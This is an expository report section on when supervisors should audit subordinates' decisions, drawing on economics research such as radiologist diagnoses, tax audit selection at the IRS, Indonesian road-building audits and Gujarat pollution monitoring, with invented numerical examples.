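Chan and colleagues studied a similar problem in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, using 5.5 million chest X-rays. If a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, the patient gets antibiotics, and afterwards it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had it. If the radiologist misses pneumonia, the symptoms eventually become clear. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if an undiagnosed patient returned with a pneumonia diagnosis within ten days.

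They could therefore see how many patients each radiologist diagnosed and how many cases each one missed, but not how many of the diagnoses were false alarms. Every patient with pneumonia is either diagnosed or missed, which gives

false alarms = diagnosed + missed − patients with pneumonia

The last term is unknown, but if patients reach radiologists more or less at random, it is about the same for every radiologist and cancels out when comparing two of them. The invented figures below, as percentages of all patients, compare three radiologists with a colleague who diagnoses the condition in 10% and misses it in 0.5%.

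| Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms compared with the colleague | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 1.5 points more | Less skilled |
| 9% | 2% | 0.5 points more | Less skilled |
| 8% | 1% | 1.5 points fewer | Could be less cautious, less skilled or both |

The radiologists in the first two rows miss more cases and also raise more false alarms, which a difference in caution alone can't explain. The radiologist in the third row misses more cases but raises fewer false alarms, so an equally skilled person who needed stronger signs before diagnosing could have the same record.

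Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, so they must also differ in skill. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

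To measure skill and caution separately, Chan and colleagues needed a model of how radiologists turn a noisy impression into a diagnosis. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in results. Radiologists also behave as if missing a case were on average 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Less skilled radiologists therefore have good reason to diagnose more patients, because they are less sure who is healthy. A supervisor who saw only their high diagnosis rates might order them to diagnose fewer patients, and they would then miss even more cases.

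These estimates depend on the form of the model, while the comparison of two radiologists depends mainly on their having similar patients. In the full sample, radiologists with high and low diagnosis rates had slightly different patients, but the main results held in a group of hospitals where the difference was negligible.

Results alone still couldn't show why some radiologists were less skilled. Chan and colleagues found that the more skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, which suggests that effort matters as well as talent. Reviewing the X-rays from missed cases would show more directly whether the signs were visible.

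### When results are enough

Experiments on accountability suggest that whether it is better to judge people on their process or their results depends on the task. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that people were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product if they expected to be judged on how they decided instead of on the result. People judged on the result have a reason to risk more money in the hope that the product recovers.

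*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found a different result in forecasting. The study randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability during a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

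Forecasting is unusually easy to evaluate by results. Forecasters answer many similar questions, the outcomes are known within months, and the predictions don't affect whether the events happen. Few delegated decisions meet all of these conditions. A loan officer who makes 20 loans a week will reach 116 in about six weeks, but the defaults may take years to appear. A judge who hears one comparable case a month needs nearly ten years to decide 116.

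Often, results can replace audits for only one of the possible decisions. A bank that makes many short-term loans can judge its approvals by their repayment records and audit only its refusals, which produce no repayment data.

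## Can the power to audit leave the supervisor worse off?

Waiting for results has another possible advantage over auditing, because subordinates who know that the supervisor can read their files may collect less evidence, write it up differently or make a different decision. The value of an audit, V, is never negative for a file that already exists, since the supervisor makes the best use of it, but the prospect of an audit may make the files worse.

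If the supervisor could make a binding promise about which files to open and how to react, the power to audit couldn't leave them worse off, because they could promise never to use it. The power can hurt them when they can't keep that promise once a useful file is available.

### Less reason to look for evidence

A subordinate who expects the supervisor to overrule them has less reason to find out which decision is best. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a subordinate who searches for a worthwhile project. More effort makes the search more likely to reveal what every project is worth. The subordinate then proposes their own favourite. In the version closest to an audit, the supervisor investigates only after receiving a proposal and, if the investigation succeeds, picks the project the supervisor prefers.

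Suppose each side's favourite project is worth 1 to that side. The subordinate's favourite is worth 0.8 on average to the supervisor, and the supervisor's favourite is worth 0.5 on average to the subordinate. If the effort needed to search successfully with probability e reduces the subordinate's payoff by e², their best choice of e is half of what they expect to gain from a successful search. With these invented numbers, more auditing makes the supervisor worse off even if reading takes no effort.

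| Share of proposals the supervisor audits | Chance that the subordinate finds a project | Supervisor's payoff from a successful search | Supervisor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Half | 37.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| All | 25% | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Once a proposal arrives, an audit raises the supervisor's payoff from 0.8 to 1, so V is 0.2. A supervisor who can audit a proposal for less than 0.2 will always do so, but would have been better off without the ability to audit.

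The harm depends on how much the subordinate minds losing control of the choice. If the supervisor's favourite project were worth 0.9 to the subordinate, the subordinate would still find a project 45% of the time under full auditing, and the supervisor's payoff would rise to 0.45.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. More monitoring then improves behaviour. In their own model, nobody knows which project is best until somebody has looked, and more interference by the supervisor reduces the subordinate's effort. A bank therefore risks this effect when it second-guesses its loan officers' judgement, but not when it audits them for theft.

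Subordinates may also withhold information that would make the supervisor's investigation easier. In the version where both sides investigate at the same time, a subordinate withholds it if e is greater than the fraction of their best payoff that the supervisor's favourite option would give them. The subordinates most likely to know the answer therefore have the most reason to withhold this information.

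### When the supervisor learns the excuse

A threat to dismiss officers for poor results works only if the supervisor would carry it out. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that easier access to information about a subordinate's performance can make it harder for the supervisor to commit to such threats, and so weaken incentives.

In an invented example of the same problem, half of all officers are able. An able officer succeeds 90% of the time with hard work and 50% of the time without it, while the others succeed 30% of the time however hard they work. After one period, the supervisor can keep the officer for a second and final period or hire a replacement, who has a 50% chance of being able.

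Suppose the supervisor sees only results and expects able officers to work hard. After a failure, the probability that the officer is able falls to 12.5%. The supervisor is then better off with a replacement, so the threat of replacement is credible. Able officers work hard as long as the burden of doing so is less than 40% of the job's value to them.

Now suppose an audit reveals whether the officer is able. The supervisor will keep an able officer who failed, because a replacement would probably be worse. Able officers expect this and stop working hard.

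| | Results only | Audit reveals ability |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the first period | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of an able officer in the second period | 65% | 75% |
| Success rate in the second period | 43% | 45% |

The audit helps the supervisor choose officers, but this adds only two percentage points in the second period, compared with a loss of 20 in the first. An audit that also revealed laziness wouldn't help, because an able officer who is lazy is still better than the average replacement.

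More precise information can also weaken a threat that the supervisor does carry out. In *More monitoring can induce less effort*, Cowen and Glazer (1996) consider a worker whose pay drops sharply if the employer observes too much shirking. Suppose the limit is 20% of working time and the employer's measurements can be wrong by up to ten percentage points. A worker who wants to be sure of avoiding the pay cut will shirk no more than 10% of the time. With exact measurements, the same worker can safely shirk 20% of the time.

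### Decisions chosen to look clever

In the cases so far, the harm came from the supervisor learning too much about the subordinate or the options. Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that seeing which decision the subordinate made can also harm a supervisor, even one who already sees whether the decision turned out well.

Prat's numerical example applies to an officer who approves or refuses insurance claims, half of which are fraudulent. Half of all officers are able. An able officer gets a suspicious impression from every fraudulent claim, but also from a random half of honest claims. Other officers get a suspicious impression from a random half of all claims, whether fraudulent or honest. Officers don't know whether they are able, and care only about whether the supervisor thinks they are.

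Suppose officers followed their impressions, and the supervisor saw each decision and later learned the truth about the claim. The supervisor would then assign these probabilities to the officer being able:

| Decision | If the claim was fraudulent | If the claim was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 67% | 50% |
| Approve | 0% | 50% |

A refusal never looks worse than an approval and sometimes looks much better, so even an officer with a favourable impression of a claim would refuse it. Officers therefore end up ignoring their impressions and treating every claim the same way, for example by refusing them all. Half of the decisions are right, and the supervisor learns nothing about which officers are able.

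If the supervisor sees only a tally of right and wrong decisions, an officer can impress them only by being right. Officers follow their impressions and are right 62.5% of the time. A right decision raises the probability that the officer is able to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%. (Prat's paper prints two-fifths for the second figure, but Bayes' rule gives one-third.)

Seeing the decisions does harm only if one decision is much better evidence of ability than the other. In this example, the harm disappears if able officers wrongly suspect no more than a quarter of honest claims. The supervisor should then look at the decisions, because officers behave just as well and their ability is easier to judge.

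The harm, though, depends on whether the supervisor also learns the results. Suppose able officers wrongly suspect 10% of honest claims. Seeing their decisions does no harm if the supervisor sees the results too. But if the supervisor never learns which claims were honest, they will judge an officer 52% likely to be able after a refusal and only 47% after an approval, so officers again do better to refuse everything. Prat shows more generally that conformity becomes more tempting when results are harder to observe.

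Reading the evidence itself could solve this problem. If the supervisor could see the officer's impression directly, the decision would reveal nothing more about the officer's ability, so the officer couldn't gain reputation by deciding against the impression. This works only if the officer can't alter the record of the impression, which is often the weak point.

The real-world evidence for Prat's model is thin. Prat cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, which found that US pension funds' share portfolios did worse than those of mutual funds. Pension fund managers have to explain their strategies to professional overseers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. This result fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

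### Evidence arranged for the reader

An audit is less useful when subordinates know what the auditor hopes to find. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers have a reason to agree with their supervisor when their pay depends on the supervisor's own judgement of their work.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. The subordinate's evidence is right 80% of the time and the supervisor's hunch 70% of the time, with independent errors. The supervisor has no other way to check the subordinate's report, so they pay a bonus when it matches the hunch. A subordinate who doesn't know the hunch earns the bonus 62% of the time by reporting honestly and 38% of the time by reporting the opposite, so they do better to report honestly. A subordinate who knows the hunch can always earn the bonus by repeating it, and the reports are then right only 70% of the time instead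 of 80%.

Prendergast finds that firms may do better without incentive pay. Dropping it keeps reports honest but removes a reason to work hard at gathering evidence. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty. Whether a firm has to choose between them therefore depends on which contracts it can write and enforce. A simpler solution is for supervisors to hide their hunches from the people who report to them, but this is difficult when they have worked together for years.

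Subordinates can also misreport the facts. In the United States, an appeals court decides legal questions afresh but has to accept a trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Shahshahani, in *The Fact-Law Distinction*, gives the example of a trial court that would like a speed limit of 60 mph and an appeals court that wants 50. If a driver was doing 52, the trial court can let the driver off by finding that the speed was 48.

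The appeals court can respond by lowering the limit to 48, but the bad limit then applies to future cases too. Suppose the written record shows 52 mph and is accurate to within 4 mph, with every speed from 48 to 56 equally likely. There is a 25% chance that the driver was below 50. Lowering the limit to 48 raises the appeals court's chance of deciding this case correctly from 25% to 75%, but moves the limit 2 mph from the one it prefers. If the court values a correct decision as much as having the limit 4 mph closer to the one it prefers, the two effects cancel exactly. A false finding by the trial court therefore succeeds when the record shows 52 or less. Above 52, the appeals court would change the limit, so the trial court doesn't make a false finding.

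In this outcome, the appeals court never has to change the limit or reverse the trial court. Shahshahani proves that the trial court can't be truthful in every case as long as the two courts disagree about the rule, but an outsider who saw a stable rule and no reversals might conclude that the findings were honest.

Some of the trial court's departures from the record help the appeals court, because the record can be misleading. Shahshahani finds that having to accept the trial court's findings helps the appeals court only if the two courts want similar rules. Otherwise, the appeals court would do better with the noisy record alone. The harm comes from the duty to accept the findings, so a supervisor who is free to disbelieve a file is in a stronger position.

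Shahshahani connects the model to what happened after *Mapp v. Ohio*, a 1961 ruling that barred state courts from using evidence from illegal searches. Police officers who used to testify that they had searched a suspect began to testify that the suspect had panicked and dropped the incriminating items on the ground. Trial judges who disliked the ruling may have accepted this testimony even when they doubted it. Shahshahani acknowledges that nobody can check this directly, because a judge who was fooled would have made the same findings.

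Clearer evidence can also give subordinates more reason to manipulate it. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, study an investor who follows a start-up's performance reports and gets occasional chances to pull out. A good start-up produces strong reports without manipulation, while a bad one can produce equally strong reports only at a cost.

If the investor rarely has a chance to pull out, clearer reports help because bad start-ups have little reason to pay for manipulation. If the investor often has the chance, clearer reports help only up to a point. When reports are nearly free of noise, a bad start-up that didn't manipulate them would be identified almost immediately, so it manipulates them nearly all the time, and the investor is no better off than with no reports. Slowing down the investor's decisions can then help, because it reduces the benefit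 of manipulation.

Bad start-ups manipulate most when their reputation is at the point where the investor would pull out. An investor with growing doubts may therefore see performance improve just before the relationship ends. Similarly, a sudden run of excellent files from a subordinate the supervisor already suspects is weak evidence of improvement.

### Cheaper audits and fewer finished projects

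Even when audits benefit the supervisor, making them cheaper can reduce how much work gets done. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, study a funder that can advance money to the same agency in every period. A committed agency always carries out the project, while an opportunistic one may pocket the money. The funder can refuse an advance, make it without an audit, or make it under an audit programme that inspects the project with a fixed probability. The agency learns the funder's choice before it acts.

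The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. A project costs the funder 1 and is worth 2 if carried out. The audit programme has a 50% chance of inspecting a project, and its inspections are always accurate. Both sides value a payoff next period at 80% of the same payoff now. Out of 1,000 agencies, 450 are committed, but the funder can't tell which. The events below follow the equilibrium that Ablyatifov and Lukyanov construct.

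1. The funder uses the audit programme for every advance until the first inspection. An agency that the inspection catches pocketing the money never gets another advance.
2. A clean inspection raises the funder's confidence that the agency is committed, to the point where further auditing is only just worth its cost. Auditing makes an opportunistic agency carry out a project worth 2, so at this point the chance that the agency is opportunistic, times 2, equals the cost of the programme.
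3. From then on, the funder uses the programme for a random half of the advances. Opportunistic agencies carry out those projects and pocket the other half of the advances. Both kinds of agency now have spotless records, so later inspections reveal nothing about which kind an agency is. They still matter, because without them opportunistic agencies would pocket everything.

If the programme costs 0.5 per advance, the funder stops auditing once it is 75% confident that the agency is committed. If the cost falls to 0.2, the funder has reason to keep auditing until it is 90% confident. A clean first inspection must then raise its confidence from 45% to 90%. Because committed agencies always pass, this can happen only if very few opportunistic agencies pass. If more passed, the funder would stay below 90% and keep auditing every advance, so opportunistic agencies would not get enough unaudited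 money later to make behaving well worthwhile. The share of opportunistic agencies that pass the first inspection therefore falls from 27% to 9%.

| In the long run, per period | Programme costs 0.5 | Programme costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed agencies still funded | 450 | 450 |
| Opportunistic agencies still funded | 150 | 50 |
| Projects carried out | 525 | 475 |
| Share of funded projects carried out | 87.5% | 95% |
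| Funder's net gain | 300 | 400 |

The funder loses 50 projects worth 100 in total. But it saves 100 on advances by funding 100 fewer agencies, and another 100 on audits. Its net gain therefore rises by 100, even though the public gets fewer finished projects. Judging the reform by the number of projects would make it look like a failure, and looking only at the agencies still receiving money would overstate the improvement.

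Being able to audit doesn't hurt this funder. Without audits, opportunistic agencies would pocket every advance, so the average project would be worth only 0.9 and the funder would support nobody. But the funder can buy too much auditing. A more thorough programme that inspects 60% of projects and costs 0.6 instead of 0.5 would raise the number of projects carried out from 525 to about 563, but lower the funder's discounted gain per agency from 0.50 to 0.45.

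Completed projects fall only among agencies that the funder would start by auditing at either price. Cheaper audits also make it worthwhile to fund agencies that are between 30% and 37.5% likely to be committed, which would otherwise get nothing. The result also relies on exact inspections. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov note that if inspectors sometimes accused honest agencies, this equilibrium would no longer hold.

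### Limiting the harm

One remedy is to audit only after the decision has taken effect. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the supervisor can stop the project later, but loses some payoff by doing so. In the earlier example, where overruling gained the supervisor 0.2 on average, suppose the gain is 0.05 in four cases out of five and 0.8 in the fifth. If stopping a project lowers the supervisor's payoff by 0.3, the supervisor will do so only in the fifth case. The subordinate then finds a project 45% of the time, and the supervisor's expected payoff is 0.405, compared with 0.25 when the supervisor could overrule every proposal without that loss. The drawback is that small mistakes stand and correcting large ones reduces the supervisor's payoff by more than it did before.

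A delay meant to prevent conformity has to last until the results are known. Prat points out that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, doesn't let citizens see the papers behind a public decision until the government has implemented it. But a reform of the health system can take years to show results, and by then the papers may be too old to help anyone choose better.

Promising not to look is harder. In Prat's model, the supervisor most needs this promise when one decision would reveal a great deal about the subordinate, which is also when breaking it is most tempting. In the claims example, if officers trusted the promise and followed their impressions, a supervisor who looked anyway and found that an officer had approved a fraudulent claim would know for certain that the officer wasn't able.

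The promise is easier to believe if the supervisor has no time to break it. Aghion and Tirole suggest giving a supervisor too many subordinates to investigate closely, and Cowen and Glazer suggest that organisations may deliberately leave monitoring to people who know little about the work. But supervisors who know less are also less likely to catch theft, and the organisation loses the deterrent effect of a believable threat of audits. This remedy therefore suits work where the main danger is lack of initiative.

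A supervisor could also audit how the subordinate gathered the evidence and leave the decision alone. An officer who knows that head office will check whether they ran the tests, but won't overrule them, keeps the reward for finding a good project. An auditor who grades thoroughness also gives subordinates less reason to guess what the auditor thinks. But subordinates can use a record of hard work to excuse failure. In Liu's *Motivating Careerists* (2026), an official chooses whether to attempt a reform and how much effort to put into it, and the supervisor wants to keep officials who share the supervisor's aims. If the supervisor sees only the policy and its result, success is the best sign of shared aims, so officials who want to keep their jobs try hard to succeed. If the supervisor also sees the effort, officials can prove they share the supervisor's aims by working hard, and keep their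 jobs even if the reform fails, so they have reason to do just enough to prove this. Liu finds that either arrangement can be better for the supervisor, but that seeing neither the effort nor the result is always the worst.

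## Do targeted audits find more than random ones in practice?

Suppose a screening rule flags 100 of 1,000 decisions as suspicious. The supervisor audits all 100 and finds 40 errors, then audits a random 100 of the other 900 and finds 3. The targeted audits found errors about 13 times as often. To find 40 errors by auditing at random from all 1,000 decisions, the supervisor would need to audit about 600.

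The flagged files overstate how common errors are, though. The error rate is 40% among the flagged files and 21.5% across all 200 audits. To get a fair estimate for all the files, the supervisor has to divide each error found by the chance that its file would be selected. The supervisor read every flagged file, so each error there counts once. Each unflagged file had a one in nine chance of being selected, so each error found among them counts as nine. The estimate is 40 + 3 × 9 = 67 errors, or 6.7%.

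This estimate is rough because the figure for the unflagged files is based on only three errors in the random sample. At 95% confidence, the sample is consistent with anything from 7 to 73 errors among the 900 unflagged files, which puts the overall error rate between 4.7% and 11.3%. One more error in the sample would have raised the estimate by almost a percentage point. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the unflagged files could plausibly have contained about 25.

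Weighting can't correct for files that had no chance of selection. A very small chance also causes trouble, because an error found in a file with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the supervisor happens to pick that file. A supervisor who wants a usable estimate should therefore give every kind of file a reasonable minimum chance of an audit.

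### How much suspicion justifies an audit

A screening rule can rank cases without settling how suspicious a case must be before it is worth investigating. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, derive a cutoff for a regulator looking for employers who discriminate. Let P be the probability that an employer is breaking the law, κ the loss from investigating an innocent employer, and γ the loss from failing to investigate a guilty one. Investigating has an expected loss of (1 − P)κ and not investigating has an expected loss of Pγ, so the regulator should investigate when

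P > κ / (κ + γ)

If missing a violation is four times as bad as investigating an innocent employer, the cutoff is 20%. (The formula resembles the one for the smallest audit rate that deters, but P here is the chance of a violation, not of an audit.) The regulator could sensibly use this cutoff even if up to 80% of the employers it investigated were innocent.

Under the same cutoff, the supervisor would audit the flagged files, where the chance of an error is 40%, and leave the rest of the 1,000 decisions alone. That is right for correcting errors, but the rule leaves out the value of what one file reveals about others. A supervisor who followed it strictly would never draw the random sample or learn about the other 27 or so errors.

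The regulator also needs a source for P. Kline and Walters use experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious job applications, some with distinctively white names and others with distinctively black ones. Suppose an employer receives two of each and calls back only the two white applicants. An employer who ignored race and called back two of the four would pick both white applicants one time in six, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of discrimination.

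The behaviour of other employers strengthens the evidence of discrimination. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, 34% of the employers who called back two applicants chose just the two white ones. An employer who ignored race would do this with probability 1/6, and Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the employers with two callbacks ignored race. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an employer who called back just the two white applicants ignored race is at most 1/6 × 0.56/0.34, or 27%.

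In a later experiment with college graduates, the same method implies that at least 85% of employers with this pattern discriminate, but a fuller statistical model of the same data estimates 62%. A regulator with a cutoff of 20% would investigate these employers under either estimate, but one with a cutoff of 75% would investigate them only under the first.

According to that fuller model, 17% of employers discriminate. Kline and Walters calculate that a regulator who sent each employer ten applications would detect 7% to 10% of the discriminators while accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 employers, the regulator would catch between 12 and 17 of the 170 who discriminate and wrongly accuse one or two. If the regulator instead investigated every employer whose callbacks passed a conventional significance test at the 1% level, it would accuse more employers, and most of the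 accusations would be wrong. There are so many more innocent employers than guilty ones that even a small share of them can outnumber the guilty ones the test catches.

These figures are a model's predictions of violations found, since no regulator followed up on the suspicious employers. They don't show whether employers would change how they hire if they knew about the test.

### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs both random and targeted audits. Each year it draws about 15,000 tax returns at random from groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line in research audits. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one estimate put at $441 billion. It also uses them to train a scoring system that helps select returns for operational audits, which are much narrower and are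 meant to collect money.

Research audits have critics, because more than half of them find little or nothing and burden people who did nothing wrong. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one programme could both collect revenue and estimate the tax gap. They took the research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were all known, and used different methods to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Each method received the results after a delay and had to estimate the average under-reporting across all the returns, including those it hadn't chosen.

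Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows.

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts the returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. It draws a bin at random, with better odds for bins with higher predictions, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
4. It weights each result by the return's chance of selection, as with the 1,000 decisions.

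| How the method chose returns | Extra tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Average error in the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 53% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 37% | 16% | 9% |
| Highest predictions plus some random returns | $41.3m | 38% | 6% | 8% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5m | 38% | 0.6% | 25% |

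Targeted audits found more than three times as much tax as random ones and fell on fewer honest taxpayers. But a supervisor who relied on targeted audits alone would have misjudged the average under-reporting by 16%. Adaptive bin sampling gave up about 7% of the revenue and removed nearly all of that bias.

Whether this makes it the best method is debatable. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with about 10% for the method in the third row, which used a model to estimate results for the returns nobody had audited. Henderson and colleagues reject that method for many public uses because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. They could measure the bias in their test because they knew the truth about every return. The IRS wouldn't know this, and could check the bias only by running more random audits.

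Choosing only the highest predictions worked surprisingly well for a method that never deliberately experiments. Such a method could keep auditing the same kinds of people and miss new kinds of evasion. Henderson and colleagues think the model's mistakes served the same purpose as experiments, because it wrongly picked many ordinary returns and learned from them. They warn that these mistakes may not be enough when there are more returns to choose from.

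The choice of method also affects who gets audited. Methods that were better at finding unpaid tax selected people with higher incomes. The most profitable methods selected more people with incomes above $1 million, and many with incomes below $200,000 who had reported more than $200,000 on their business or farm forms.

One method favoured returns whose predictions were uncertain. It audited even more high earners, but found no more tax than a method that followed only the predictions. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, perhaps because there were few such returns to learn from, or because even a thorough audit misses some of what wealthy people hide. If the second explanation is right, more audits of the same kind would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

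The study measures errors found and knowledge gained. It can't measure deterrence, because the taxpayers had filed their returns years earlier. If people worked out which returns the new method tends to select for audit, some would presumably change what they reported, and the predictions would become less accurate.

### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the threat of an audit reduces theft in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Normally, a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In a randomly chosen group of subdistricts, officials told villages before construction that an audit was certain and that auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

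Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Since some material is always lost during construction, the team also built four short test roads to see how much loss was normal.

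About 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing in villages without the threat of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is slightly less than twice its standard error, and one way of adjusting for location reduces it to 4.8 points. Including smaller structures, such as culverts and retaining walls, gives a steadier result of about 9 points.

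The engineers finished their measurements before the final round of audits, so the auditors' corrections can't explain most of the improvement. Auditors had already visited one village in each of these subdistricts during construction, but those villages did no better than the others expecting an audit. The fall in theft therefore seems to come from the threat of an audit. Because the experiment compared a near-certain audit with a rare one, it can't show whether targeted audits would have deterred more theft than random ones.

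A fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because the auditors' findings usually didn't prove theft and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors found some problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper bids. These findings were still informative, since a village whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report, Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

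Some officials may have switched to favours that the auditors didn't check. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken notes that officials worried about an audit might instead hire relatives because they are reliable. But people with many other social ties in the village didn't gain in the same way, so favouritism is the more likely explanation.

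Olken also tested a form of complaint by handing out hundreds of invitations, in some villages, to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials didn't fall. Workers had a reason to fight for their own pay, but nobody had much personal reason to check the materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, return to this experiment and find that such participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and no effect in villages with one. A supervisor who adds audits may therefore lose some of the monitoring that other people were doing for free.

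### Pollution reports in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Because the plants choose and pay these firms, the firms have a reason to report low readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. The private firms are called auditors, but in this report's terms they are the subordinates, because the regulator relies on their reports. The closest thing to an audit was a "backcheck", in which an independent engineering college repeated the measurements.

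The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things.

- They assigned each plant a measuring firm at random.
- A central fund paid the firms a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that plants usually paid.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. The firms knew the rate but not which readings.
- In the second year, firms whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more.

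The researchers also ordered backchecks at some plants under the old system, without telling the firms, to test how honest the usual reports were. For airborne particles, the firms had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the backchecks found only 41% within it. The reported readings clustered just under the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backchecks. A regulator without the money for many backchecks could have used this clustering to decide which firms to check first.

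Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants.

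This is strong evidence that both reporting and emissions changed. It is weaker evidence that the random checks caused the change, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package and can't separate their effects. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their measuring firm, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with backchecks.

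### More inspections, or better-chosen ones?

A second experiment by the same researchers, run with the regulator's own inspectors, comes closest to a direct comparison of targeted and random audits (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). It roughly doubled the number of inspections for a randomly chosen group of plants, so the inspectors couldn't decide where the extra visits went.

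Compliance rose only slightly. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that some plants just above the legal limit moved to just below it, while the rest changed little. The extra inspections found many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times. The regulator penalised only the worst offenders, so an average plant faced little risk of a penalty even if it was inspected daily.

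The regulator already knew where many of the worst offenders were. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way reduce pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

That comparison comes from a simulation. No group of plants received extra inspections chosen by the inspectors, so the researchers used a model of how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond to estimate what those visits would have done. The model assumes that inspectors choose visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. If they were sometimes lenient with well-connected plants, their discretion would be worth less. But the experiment does support the idea that inspectors knew something useful, because the random visits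 found fewer extreme polluters than the inspectors' own visits did.

The random inspections reduced pollution less than hoped, but they were a good test of the inspectors' watch list, just as the random 100 files were a test of the screening rule. If the inspections had found many extreme polluters that inspectors had been ignoring, the case for discretion would have failed. A regulator that targets most of its inspections could keep a few random ones to test its targeting.

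Better information might help more than either kind of inspection. Duflo and colleagues found that even the regulator's targeting relied on poor information about pollution. According to the summary, the regulator judges a plant's whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. The summary suggests monitors that send readings continuously, and says the law may also have to change because the present limits assume in-person inspections.

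### Random reviews that changed nothing

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who have been refused benefits such as disability compensation. For nearly 15 years, it picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time lawyers to review. If a reviewer found a legal error, the team sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

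In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether quality review worked. Cases were selected for review at random, so the reviewed cases should have differed from the others only in being reviewed. The study found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. With tens of thousands of reviewed cases, chance is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

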